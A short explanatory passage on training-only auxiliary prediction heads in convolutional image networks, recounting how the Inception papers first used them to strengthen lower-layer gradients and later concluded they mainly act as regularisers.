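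Prediction heads used only in training are older than transformers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) attached two small classifiers to the middle of an image network, partly to strengthen the gradient in its lower layers. They predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, their losses had a weight of 0.3, and they were removed after training. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) later found that such classifiers didn't speed up early training, when a stronger gradient should have helped most. They only raised the final accuracy slightly, and removing the lower of the two did no harm. The paper concludes that they probably help by reducing overfitting, as regularisers do, rather than by strengthening the gradient in the lower layers.
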